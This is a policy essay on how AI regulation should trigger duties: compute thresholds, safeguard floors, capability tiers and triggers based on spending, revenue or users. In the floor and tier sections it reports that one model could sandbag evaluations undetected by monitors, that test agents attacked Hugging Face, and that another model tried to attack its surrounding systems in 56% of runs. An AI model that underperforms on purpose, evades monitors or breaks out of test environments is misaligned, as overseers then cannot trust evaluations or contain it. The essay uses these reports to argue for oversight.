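*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most developed version of the argument. Regulators face a trade-off between measures that are easy to take and measures that track danger closely. The paper proposes using both kinds and matching the weight of each duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. Under this approach, a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Burdensome or final requirements should depend on a better measure, such as a capability evaluation.

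Training compute suits the first job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler point to similar filters elsewhere. In ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

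They would also keep compute out of most AI law. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and a model of any size can infringe copyright. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts a threshold as a useful first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

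Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year, of which 5 are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 20 models, including 4 of the 5. Regulators then need 20 full evaluations instead of 200. At 20 business days each, the minimum that the EU Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations, testing takes 400 business days instead of 4,000. The threshold misses one dangerous model, but 1 in 5 of the selected models is dangerous, compared with 1 in 180 of the rest.

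The filter also makes developers test 16 harmless models and lets one dangerous model reach the public without a full evaluation. Some such misses are unavoidable because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. A regulator could lower the threshold enough to include the fifth dangerous model, but if that model ranked 60th by compute, finding it would take 40 more evaluations. A regulator with the power to designate individual models below the threshold could find it with far fewer.

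| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 200 | 5 |
| Threshold | 20 | 4 |
| Lower threshold | 60 | 5 |
| Threshold, plus 10 well-chosen designations | 30 | 5 |
| Threshold, plus 10 designations at random | 30 | 4, with a 6% chance of the fifth |

The last two rows differ only in what the regulator knows. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider, among other things, a model's number of parameters, the quality and quantity of its training data, and its number of users. The number of users becomes clear only after release, which is too late if the developer has published the weights.

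Transformer argues on practical grounds for a threshold, even if it misses some dangerous models. Without one, every start-up would have to pay to test for dangerous capabilities in models that almost certainly lack them. If tests found nothing dangerous in one generation of large models, regulators could raise the threshold for the next.

### Why a filter is not a backstop

The example so far assumes that the evaluations make no mistakes. Suppose instead that they wrongly clear one of the four dangerous models above the threshold. Two of the five dangerous models now lack the safeguards they need, one because it is below the threshold and one because of the evaluation error. A model gets safeguards only if it is above the threshold and the evaluations identify it as dangerous, so an error at either stage can leave a dangerous model without them.

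The leverage ratio works alongside the detailed rule, so an optimistic risk model cannot reduce a bank's requirement below it. The equivalent for an AI model above a compute threshold would be

required safeguards = the floor, plus anything more that the test results call for.

A filter doesn't guarantee any minimum safeguards. If the tests wrongly indicate low risk, the model can go without strong safeguards however much compute its developer used. A backstop has to keep working when the tests are wrong.

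The closest thing in current law is the EU's presumption that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, because the heavier duties remain if the provider's evidence against it is inconclusive. The presumption therefore offers protection when a model's risk is unknown. It offers much less when the provider's tests are persuasive but wrong, since the Commission may then exempt the model. Heim and Koessler welcome the exemption because it would let the provider of a harmless model stop further assessments and drop precautions it had already taken. Banks cannot get such an exemption from the leverage ratio, however good their risk models look.

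Even when nobody rebuts the presumption, it only keeps the model under the heavier rules, which leave many safeguards to the provider's judgement.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reverses the roles of the two measures. It proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, and argues that evaluations cannot be the main trigger because they miss kinds of failure nobody has thought to test for. Regulators would instead use broad sets of evaluations to adjust the threshold over time. One reassuring test would not exempt a developer from the threshold, although reassuring results across many models might lead regulators to raise it for everyone. This is closer to a backstop, but the threshold would stop safe models too, which is the main objection to any cap.

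### What a floor could contain

A floor could be much milder than a cap, because developers could still train and release larger models. Heim and Koessler propose a partial version, in which a compute threshold would trigger a few precautions, such as stronger security, but the developer could relax them if the model turned out to be safe enough.

The argument for making some precautions permanent is that a low test score is weak evidence of low ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, and in other tests it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, so the result doesn't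 show that the model habitually underperforms. But a rule that allows safeguards to be removed after a low score still depends on models not deliberately underperforming.

Testing can also cause harm before it produces a result. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says, based on later testing, that the safeguards protecting its products at the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI apparently had adequate safeguards but was not using them in the test. A duty to isolate test environments for every model above a compute threshold would have covered that gap without anyone first having to rate the model as dangerous.

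A rating based on ability can also put the model that misbehaves less often in the stricter class. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards. Astra, which has the higher rating of "Critical", never tried in this test. Astra could still do more damage if it misbehaved, so both models need containment.

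A floor might therefore include four duties, most of which already exist in some form.

| Duty | Why test results should not remove it | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights to a set standard | Thieves could copy the weights before testing ends | EU Code of Practice, with an exemption for models weaker than those already available for download |
| Isolate test environments from outside systems | A test can itself cause harm | Controls that OpenAI announced for its more capable models in August 2026 |
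| Report serious incidents | Incidents can reveal abilities that tests missed | All four AI laws, although the state laws leave out many near misses |
| Give independent evaluators access | Outsiders may find what the developer's tests missed | EU Code of Practice, with exemptions |

Incident reporting is already a minimum requirement in California, New York and Illinois, where the duty depends on compute, not test results. In the EU, a provider that rebuts the presumption of systemic risk avoids the corresponding duty.

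A floor has to be fairly cheap because it would also apply to developers of harmless models, which make up 16 of the 20 models above the threshold in the example. Constant monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions would probably cost too much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of compute. That expense may be reasonable for a model as capable as Astra, but it is hard to justify for every model above a compute threshold.

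### Capability tiers as the simple layer

Expensive safeguards could instead depend on capability tiers, which are broad classes of ability with safeguards fixed in advance. Some developers already use such tiers. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in one of these areas would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model rated Critical would create a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development.

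Coarse tiers require less precision than a formula such as Mehta's, in which a small change in one factor can change the requirements. An assessor only has to decide which tier a model belongs in, and most small errors will not change the answer. The tiers resemble the five risk weights of Basel I in this respect.

Under Basel I, a bank could find an asset's risk weight from its type. To decide whether a model is Critical, OpenAI runs automated tests, may ask experts to investigate further, and then applies what it calls "holistic judgment". An internal safety group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Assigning a model to a tier is therefore complicated, even though the consequences of each tier are simple. If the tests underestimate a model's capabilities, it goes into the wrong tier and gets the wrong safeguards, so the tiers cannot serve as a backstop to the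 tests.

#### OpenAI's first Critical rating

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any area. For cybersecurity, that means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability, so its pause on some internal work began while the rating was still in doubt. Like the EU's presumption, this put the burden of proof on showing safety.

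In further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

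The episode is good evidence that a tier can change what a company does, but not that companies decide on safeguards in advance. The April 2025 version of the framework specified no safeguards for Critical models, and instead required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework on 18 August, when the company already suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI held back some large training runs during those weeks but continued smaller ones under stricter controls.

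OpenAI also decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough, because the framework lets the company choose the pass mark for each one. The safeguards were a large improvement. In tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But for tiers to work as a simple rule, a legislature would have to set the required safeguards and their pass marks before a model reached the tier.

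#### Anthropic's thresholds for biology and AI research

Anthropic has two biology thresholds. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one concerns help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

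Anthropic handled its threshold for AI research differently. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a single model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The company as a whole also meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

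In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the company's unpublished figures that the factor was 1.97. At that rate, a year of work falls short of the threshold by only 11 days of progress, which is far too little for anyone to measure reliably. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

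On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that Mythos 5.2 itself probably did not meet the threshold. It is sensible to base this decision on expectations because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. In a filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

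However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. The EU's duty to notify the Commission in advance also relies on a forecast, but one based on a training plan, which an inspector can compare with the chips the company has booked. Anthropic's decision made its own duties stricter, so the lack of evidence is less worrying than if a company had used a private forecast to stay below a threshold.

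Anthropic can continue its research after the threshold is met, but its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and do more security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Whether the second layer is worth its cost

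Critics of a combined system can object that it makes companies pay to comply with two sets of rules when only one will usually matter. This objection has some support in banking, where the same capital counts towards both requirements and only the larger one binds.

The duties in AI regulation are more varied, so a security floor and a tier that requires filters can both constrain a developer at once. This weakens the complaint about idle rules but strengthens the one about cost, because the developer has to pay for security and filters separately.

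Suppose a floor costs $2 million a year for each of the 20 models in the example, or $40 million in all. Most of its value comes from the one dangerous model that the tests wrongly cleared. If that model might cause $1 billion of damage, the floor has to reduce the chance of that damage by 4 percentage points to pay for itself. If the damage might reach $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points is enough. A floor is therefore easiest to justify for the largest harms, provided it reduces their probability at all.

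A floor should add little when the detailed assessment is right. A floor that is too strict is a bigger problem, because it gives developers less reason to improve their models' safety or their tests, much as a high leverage ratio gives banks less reason to hold safe assets. Regulators could watch for this by recording how often test results lead to stricter requirements than the floor. If they almost never do, either the floor is too high or the tests are too lenient, and independent evaluations of a few models would help show which.

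## Which measure should decide who is regulated

A floor, a cap or a duty to publish a safety plan needs a rule for which developers it covers. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute, and the three states add revenue. A legislature could also use the cost of training, spending on research and development (R&D), the number of users or scores on capability tests.

The choice depends partly on what the law is for. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, note that "frontier" can mean the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold has to rise as models improve. It can also mean every model above some level of risk, a group that keeps growing and eventually includes models far behind the best. They thought it more feasible to regulate the most advanced models, with rules that help governments anticipate developments. Bommasani and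 colleagues likewise recommend matching the measure to the aim. A law meant to protect start-ups might use headcount or revenue, while a law meant to prevent misuse might use tests of dangerous abilities.

### Six tests of a trigger

A good trigger tracks risk, so that most dangerous models fall above it and most harmless ones below. Regulators should be able to measure it, and preferably outsiders should too. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect if each company alone decides whether the rule covers it, and they cite an earlier AI policy in New York as an example. Developers should know whether the rule will apply to them before training ends, because a duty to protect a model's weights is of little use if it begins after a theft. The trigger should also be hard to manipulate, keep its meaning from year to year and spare small firms that pose little danger.

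| Trigger | Tracks risk? | Measurable? | Known before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly: larger training runs usually give abler models, but the figure ignores safeguards and use | Yes: it follows from the chips and the hours they ran | Yes: the developer plans it |
| Training cost | Partly: it has the same gaps as compute, and prices vary | Partly: a company that owns its chips has no rental bill to show | Mostly: the developer has a budget but may exceed it |
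| Company revenue | Barely: sales of any product count | Yes: companies already calculate it | Yes: the law can use last year's figure |
| R&D spending | Partly: it shows the scale of a company's AI work, but not what any model can do | Partly: someone has to separate AI research from other work | Yes: the law can use last year's spending and this year's budget |
| Number of users | Partly: it shows how far a failure could spread, but a few users can do great harm | Partly: a developer can count accounts, but not people running downloaded copies | No: users arrive after release |
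| Capability scores | Mostly: they measure ability directly, but not safeguards or access | Partly: results depend on the tests and the effort behind them | No: testers need a trained model |

| Trigger | Hard to manipulate? | Stable in meaning? | Spares small firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly: hardware records help, but developers can count operations in different ways | No: better algorithms get more ability from each operation | Mostly: few small firms can afford 10²⁶ operations |
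| Training cost | No: a company can choose how to price its own chips | No: a dollar buys more computation each year | Yes: a small firm can't spend $100 million on one model |
| Company revenue | Mostly: companies want more sales, and auditors check the figures | Yes: only inflation changes it much | Yes: even if their models are dangerous |
| R&D spending | Partly: a company can relabel work, but the biggest spenders are easy to identify | Mostly: the leading companies change more slowly than their models | Yes: at a threshold as high as $1 billion |
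| Number of users | Mostly: companies want more users, though they can choose how to count them | Partly: one account may serve one person or run thousands of agents | Mostly: but a small firm's product can become popular |
| Capability scores | No: a developer can test half-heartedly, and a model can underperform | Partly: a score keeps its meaning only while the tests and method stay the same | No: a small firm with a strong model is above the line |

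Revenue does well on every test except the most important one, which is how well it measures danger. Capability scores come closest to measuring danger but do badly on most of the practical tests. The other four measures fall in between, so relying on any single measure means giving up either accuracy or ease of use.

### What o1 showed about model-based triggers

Compute, training cost and capability scores all describe a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025), argue that legal duties should instead be triggered by a feature of the company, such as its spending. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

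Their main example is OpenAI's o1. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute. Its supporters saw the compute figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4, and many people expected OpenAI's next model to be much larger. Instead, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in the month of the veto. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

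Experts disagreed about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. A Microsoft paper, possibly by accident, listed o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size would take about 170 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as in the earlier example, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and programming. All these models also do better with more inference compute, which a training threshold doesn't count.

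Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies. They object that this one depends on training compute remaining the main source of a model's ability, an assumption that o1 undermined within weeks. They also expect disputes over what counts as training compute. They know of no better model-level proxy, and they are wary of naming dangerous properties directly in the law. Researchers disagree about how to measure those properties, and developers have a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring regulation.

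The evidence for their complaint has grown. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's very largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. If so, the company is a frontier developer under the state laws, but many of its strong models are not frontier models. The California act requires the safety framework and the reports at release only for frontier models, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so these requirements would not apply to much of what the company sells.

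A cost trigger has the same weakness. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by the AI commentator Ethan Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). The model would have met neither of SB 1047's conditions, although Bommasani and colleagues listed it among the leading frontier models of March 2025.

### A trigger based on R&D spending

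Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger based on spending. A "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on covered AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Covered research means any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The model's adaptability or reasoning should be "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

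The wording is an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. The reference to planned spending would cover a new laboratory in its first expensive year, before it had any record of spending.

The main argument for a trigger based on company spending is that companies change more slowly than models. About five to ten American firms were at the frontier in 2025, and a legislator with no technical background can understand what they spend much more easily than how they train their models. A $1 billion threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the companies that matter most.

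Ball had made a related argument in a 2024 Hyperdimensional newsletter, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. It points out that companies try to reduce their use of compute even without regulation because it is a cost, whereas they generally want to grow. A trigger based on size therefore works with their incentives. But this argument supports thresholds based on revenue or user numbers better than those based on R&D spending, because R&D is a cost too. A company that found a way to do the same research for half the money might drop below the threshold without becoming any less dangerous. This matters little while the leading developers compete by spending far more than $1 billion, but it would matter more if AI systems made research much cheaper.

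### Risks that belong to no single model

The second half of the proposal concerns what a covered company must do. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, but it regulates banks and insurers largely as companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how risk changes. A drug maker's later actions seldom make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI resembles banking because a model's safety depends on how its developer monitors, updates and protects it from day to day.

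Some of the risks they describe don't come from a model's properties. A developer might fail to guard a powerful training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build its own models. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the systems that keep internal models under control. A company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent both.

Other risks arise when models are combined. Suppose a developer has removed all dangerous knowledge of biology from a highly capable agent, but also has an older, weaker model that still has some. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could get that knowledge from the weaker model. Hundreds of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none took enough compute to train to cross a threshold.

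A company-wide duty could cover these cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might have to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or running, and explain how it looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would spare legislators from having to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or even inspections like those at nuclear power plants, but the paper doesn't choose among these options.

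This is a good argument for company-wide duties, but those duties don't require a spending trigger. A law could impose them on any developer that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. California's law partly does this by requiring a large developer's framework to address internal governance and the internal use of models, but only for its frontier models. The case for replacing compute with spending therefore rests mainly on o1 and the models that followed it.

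### Small companies with dangerous models and large companies without them

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general thresholds based on company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, has built highly influential models, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. A size threshold could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

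The spending trigger largely resolves the complaint about large companies. A supermarket chain with sales of $100 billion would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and AI R&D spending is not one of those.

Entity-based regulation would miss a small company with one dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the leading companies would still create new risks. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had dangerous models, a separate set of rules could cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess and use such models, which would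 threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident in recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. California's legislature took a similar position in SB 53, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and leaving that problem to future legislation.

Companies might also split their research between several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking law does when companies are under common control. They also expect any attempt to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

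What counts as AI research is harder to settle. Larsen and Dean admit that their category of capabilities research has many edge cases. But these matter more for their cap, which would depend on the exact share, than for a trigger, which would depend only on whether a company spends more than $1 billion. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, no reasonable dispute over edge cases would change the answer.

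### Why the state laws added revenue

State laws added revenue thresholds to limit the stricter duties to companies that can bear them. SB 53's findings mention the need to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a compute threshold alone does this less well as compute becomes cheaper. SB 1047 had dealt with the problem by adding a training cost threshold of $100 million. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that New York's original RAISE Act did the same, until amendments in March 2026 replaced its wording with California's.

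California's exact revenue threshold was a political compromise. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opposition. The same amendments created the two tiers, with stricter duties for "better-resourced" developers and basic ones for everyone else above the compute threshold.

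But revenue doesn't measure resources very well. A laboratory could raise $6 billion from investors and sell almost nothing. It could afford thousands of chips, and certainly a safety framework, yet all three state laws would put it in the lighter tier, where the duties carry no fines. Its investors' revenue would count only if they controlled the laboratory, so a large technology company's minority stake would normally make no difference.

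The test also lags behind a laboratory's growth because it uses the previous year's revenue. A laboratory whose annual revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028, and its models could improve a great deal during 2027.

California could fix this by counting a developer as large if it had $500 million in revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. The change would fit the act's aims, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations are meant to keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced frontier developers", and a laboratory with $6 billion fits that description.

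### Users and benchmarks in the EU's Annex XIII

The EU allows other measures to count, but none is decisive. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. As Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, the list includes the model's parameters, its training data, the estimated cost, time or energy of training, and results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It also includes the model's reach, measured by whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users or by its number of registered end users.

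Suppose a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 12,000 businesses connect it to their payment systems. Its compute alone would not bring it under the heavier rules, but its number of business users would support designating it for them, as would benchmark results close to those of the best models. Sexton (2026) observes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that the laws in California and New York do not explicitly provide for designating models in this way.

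User numbers can reveal a danger that tests of ability miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on. An attacker who hid instructions in web pages that the system reads could cause enormous damage, even if the model could not design a weapon or plan a cyberattack. But user numbers don't help with a model that a developer runs only internally. They are also unreliable for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer may not know who is using them.

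### What a capability index measures

One benchmark reveals little about a general-purpose model, so researchers combine many. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 37 of them, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Its statistical method is item response theory, as the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who took different papers. It places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, and finds the values that best fit all the known results. In a simple version,

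expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s is how steeply results on that benchmark rise with ability.

If two invented benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, and s is 0.1 for both, a model with an ability of 140 should get 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model with an ability of 150 should get 88% and 50%. If nobody has run the harder benchmark on a model, its result on the easier one still gives an estimate of its ability, so the index can compare models that took different tests. On the real scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

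Unlike pretraining loss, such an index reflects what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, adds that o1 scored 142.5 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which relies mostly on private benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, another page of the same explainer, warns against comparing them directly with the public scores.

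Testers can't score a model's capabilities before it exists. They can test unfinished versions, but reinforcement learning may then make the model much more capable, as it did between GPT-4o and o1. A capability score therefore comes too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, such as securing the weights or isolating the test environment.

A model's capability score also depends on how many tokens the testers let it use. In AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A law that used capability scores would therefore have to specify the token budget.

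The method can change too. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index now uses each model's best result across all its settings, instead of scoring each setting separately. If a legal threshold were tied to the index, a revision like this could bring an unchanged model under the law. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper problem that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, so the step from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than the step from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for measuring the speed of progress, but less so for a legal threshold, which only requires models to be ranked in the right order.

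A general score can also miss a specific danger, because a model that is mediocre at most things may still be excellent at designing pathogens. Maldonado therefore wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to develop and regularly update a definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risk. This would track danger better than compute does. But the centre would still need a way to choose which models to test, and compute or spending would be the obvious first filter.

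### Three developers under every trigger

This example compares three invented companies. The first is a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors, a very large model and few customers. The second is a retailer that has trained a modest model for its suppliers and shoppers. The third is a biotechnology start-up with 40 staff and a small model that can give expert help with making a pathogen. The training costs assume that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, and costs $2 an hour. The capability threshold of 150 is also invented, but the other thresholds come from the laws and proposals above.

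| Trigger | Laboratory | Retailer | Biotechnology start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Covered: 3 × 10²⁶ | Not covered: 2 × 10²⁴ | Not covered: 10²⁴ |
| Training cost above $100 million | Covered: $417 million | Not covered: $2.8 million | Not covered: $1.4 million |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered: $30 million | Covered: $100 billion | Not covered: $5 million |
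| AI R&D above $1 billion a year | Covered: $2 billion | Not covered: $150 million | Not covered: $10 million |
| At least 10,000 business users | Not covered: 400 | Covered: 15,000 | Not covered: 300 |
| Capability score above 150 | Covered, but only after training: 158 | Not covered: 118 | Not covered: 135 |

A threshold based on revenue or user numbers would cover only the retailer, which is probably the least dangerous of the three. One based on compute, training cost, R&D spending or capability scores would cover the laboratory. None of the six measures would cover the start-up.

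The stricter tier of the state laws applies only to companies with both high compute and high revenue, so it covers none of these companies. The laboratory has too little revenue, the retailer has too little compute, and the start-up has too little of both. Replacing the revenue test with a test of R&D spending would cover the laboratory but not the other two.

In the EU, the laboratory's model would be well above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The retailer's number of business users would count towards designating its model, but the model's weak benchmark results would count against it. The Commission could also designate the start-up's model if the scientific panel alerted it. But someone would first have to test whether the model helps with pathogens and tell the panel, and none of the six triggers would require the start-up to run that test.

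## How quickly each kind of rule goes out of date

A trigger that selects the right developers today may select the wrong ones in two years. Training compute looked like a lasting measure while most progress came from larger pretraining runs. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could then see who was scaling up by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a run would produce from scaling laws, which relate compute to performance. Compute thresholds have since begun to go out of date because companies train more models above any fixed number each year, and better methods let them build equally capable models below it. Detailed rules go out of date mainly because models become too capable for the tests.

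### How many models will exceed a fixed threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028. It bases the forecast on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

They first projected the total compute used for AI. The database implied growth of 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis of chip supply and spending implied 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a weighted average of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

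Kumar and Manning next divided that compute between large and small models. In 2023, 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That share was 1.22 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about eight models of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The pattern had been fairly stable for years, so they applied it to later years, scaled up to match the largest run. The size of that run is a major uncertainty, because the largest model accounted for 46% of the year's training compute in 2020 but only 15% in 2022.

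| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (American states) | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528 models. The two forecasts are compatible, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they used separate data.

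The number of models the EU regulates could be higher or lower than forecast. The AI Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU and may not cover image generators. But it could apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out. The database also omits obscure models, so the true counts are probably higher, especially far below the frontier.

Growth on this scale is already a political issue. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his prediction that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to *David Sacks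 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes).

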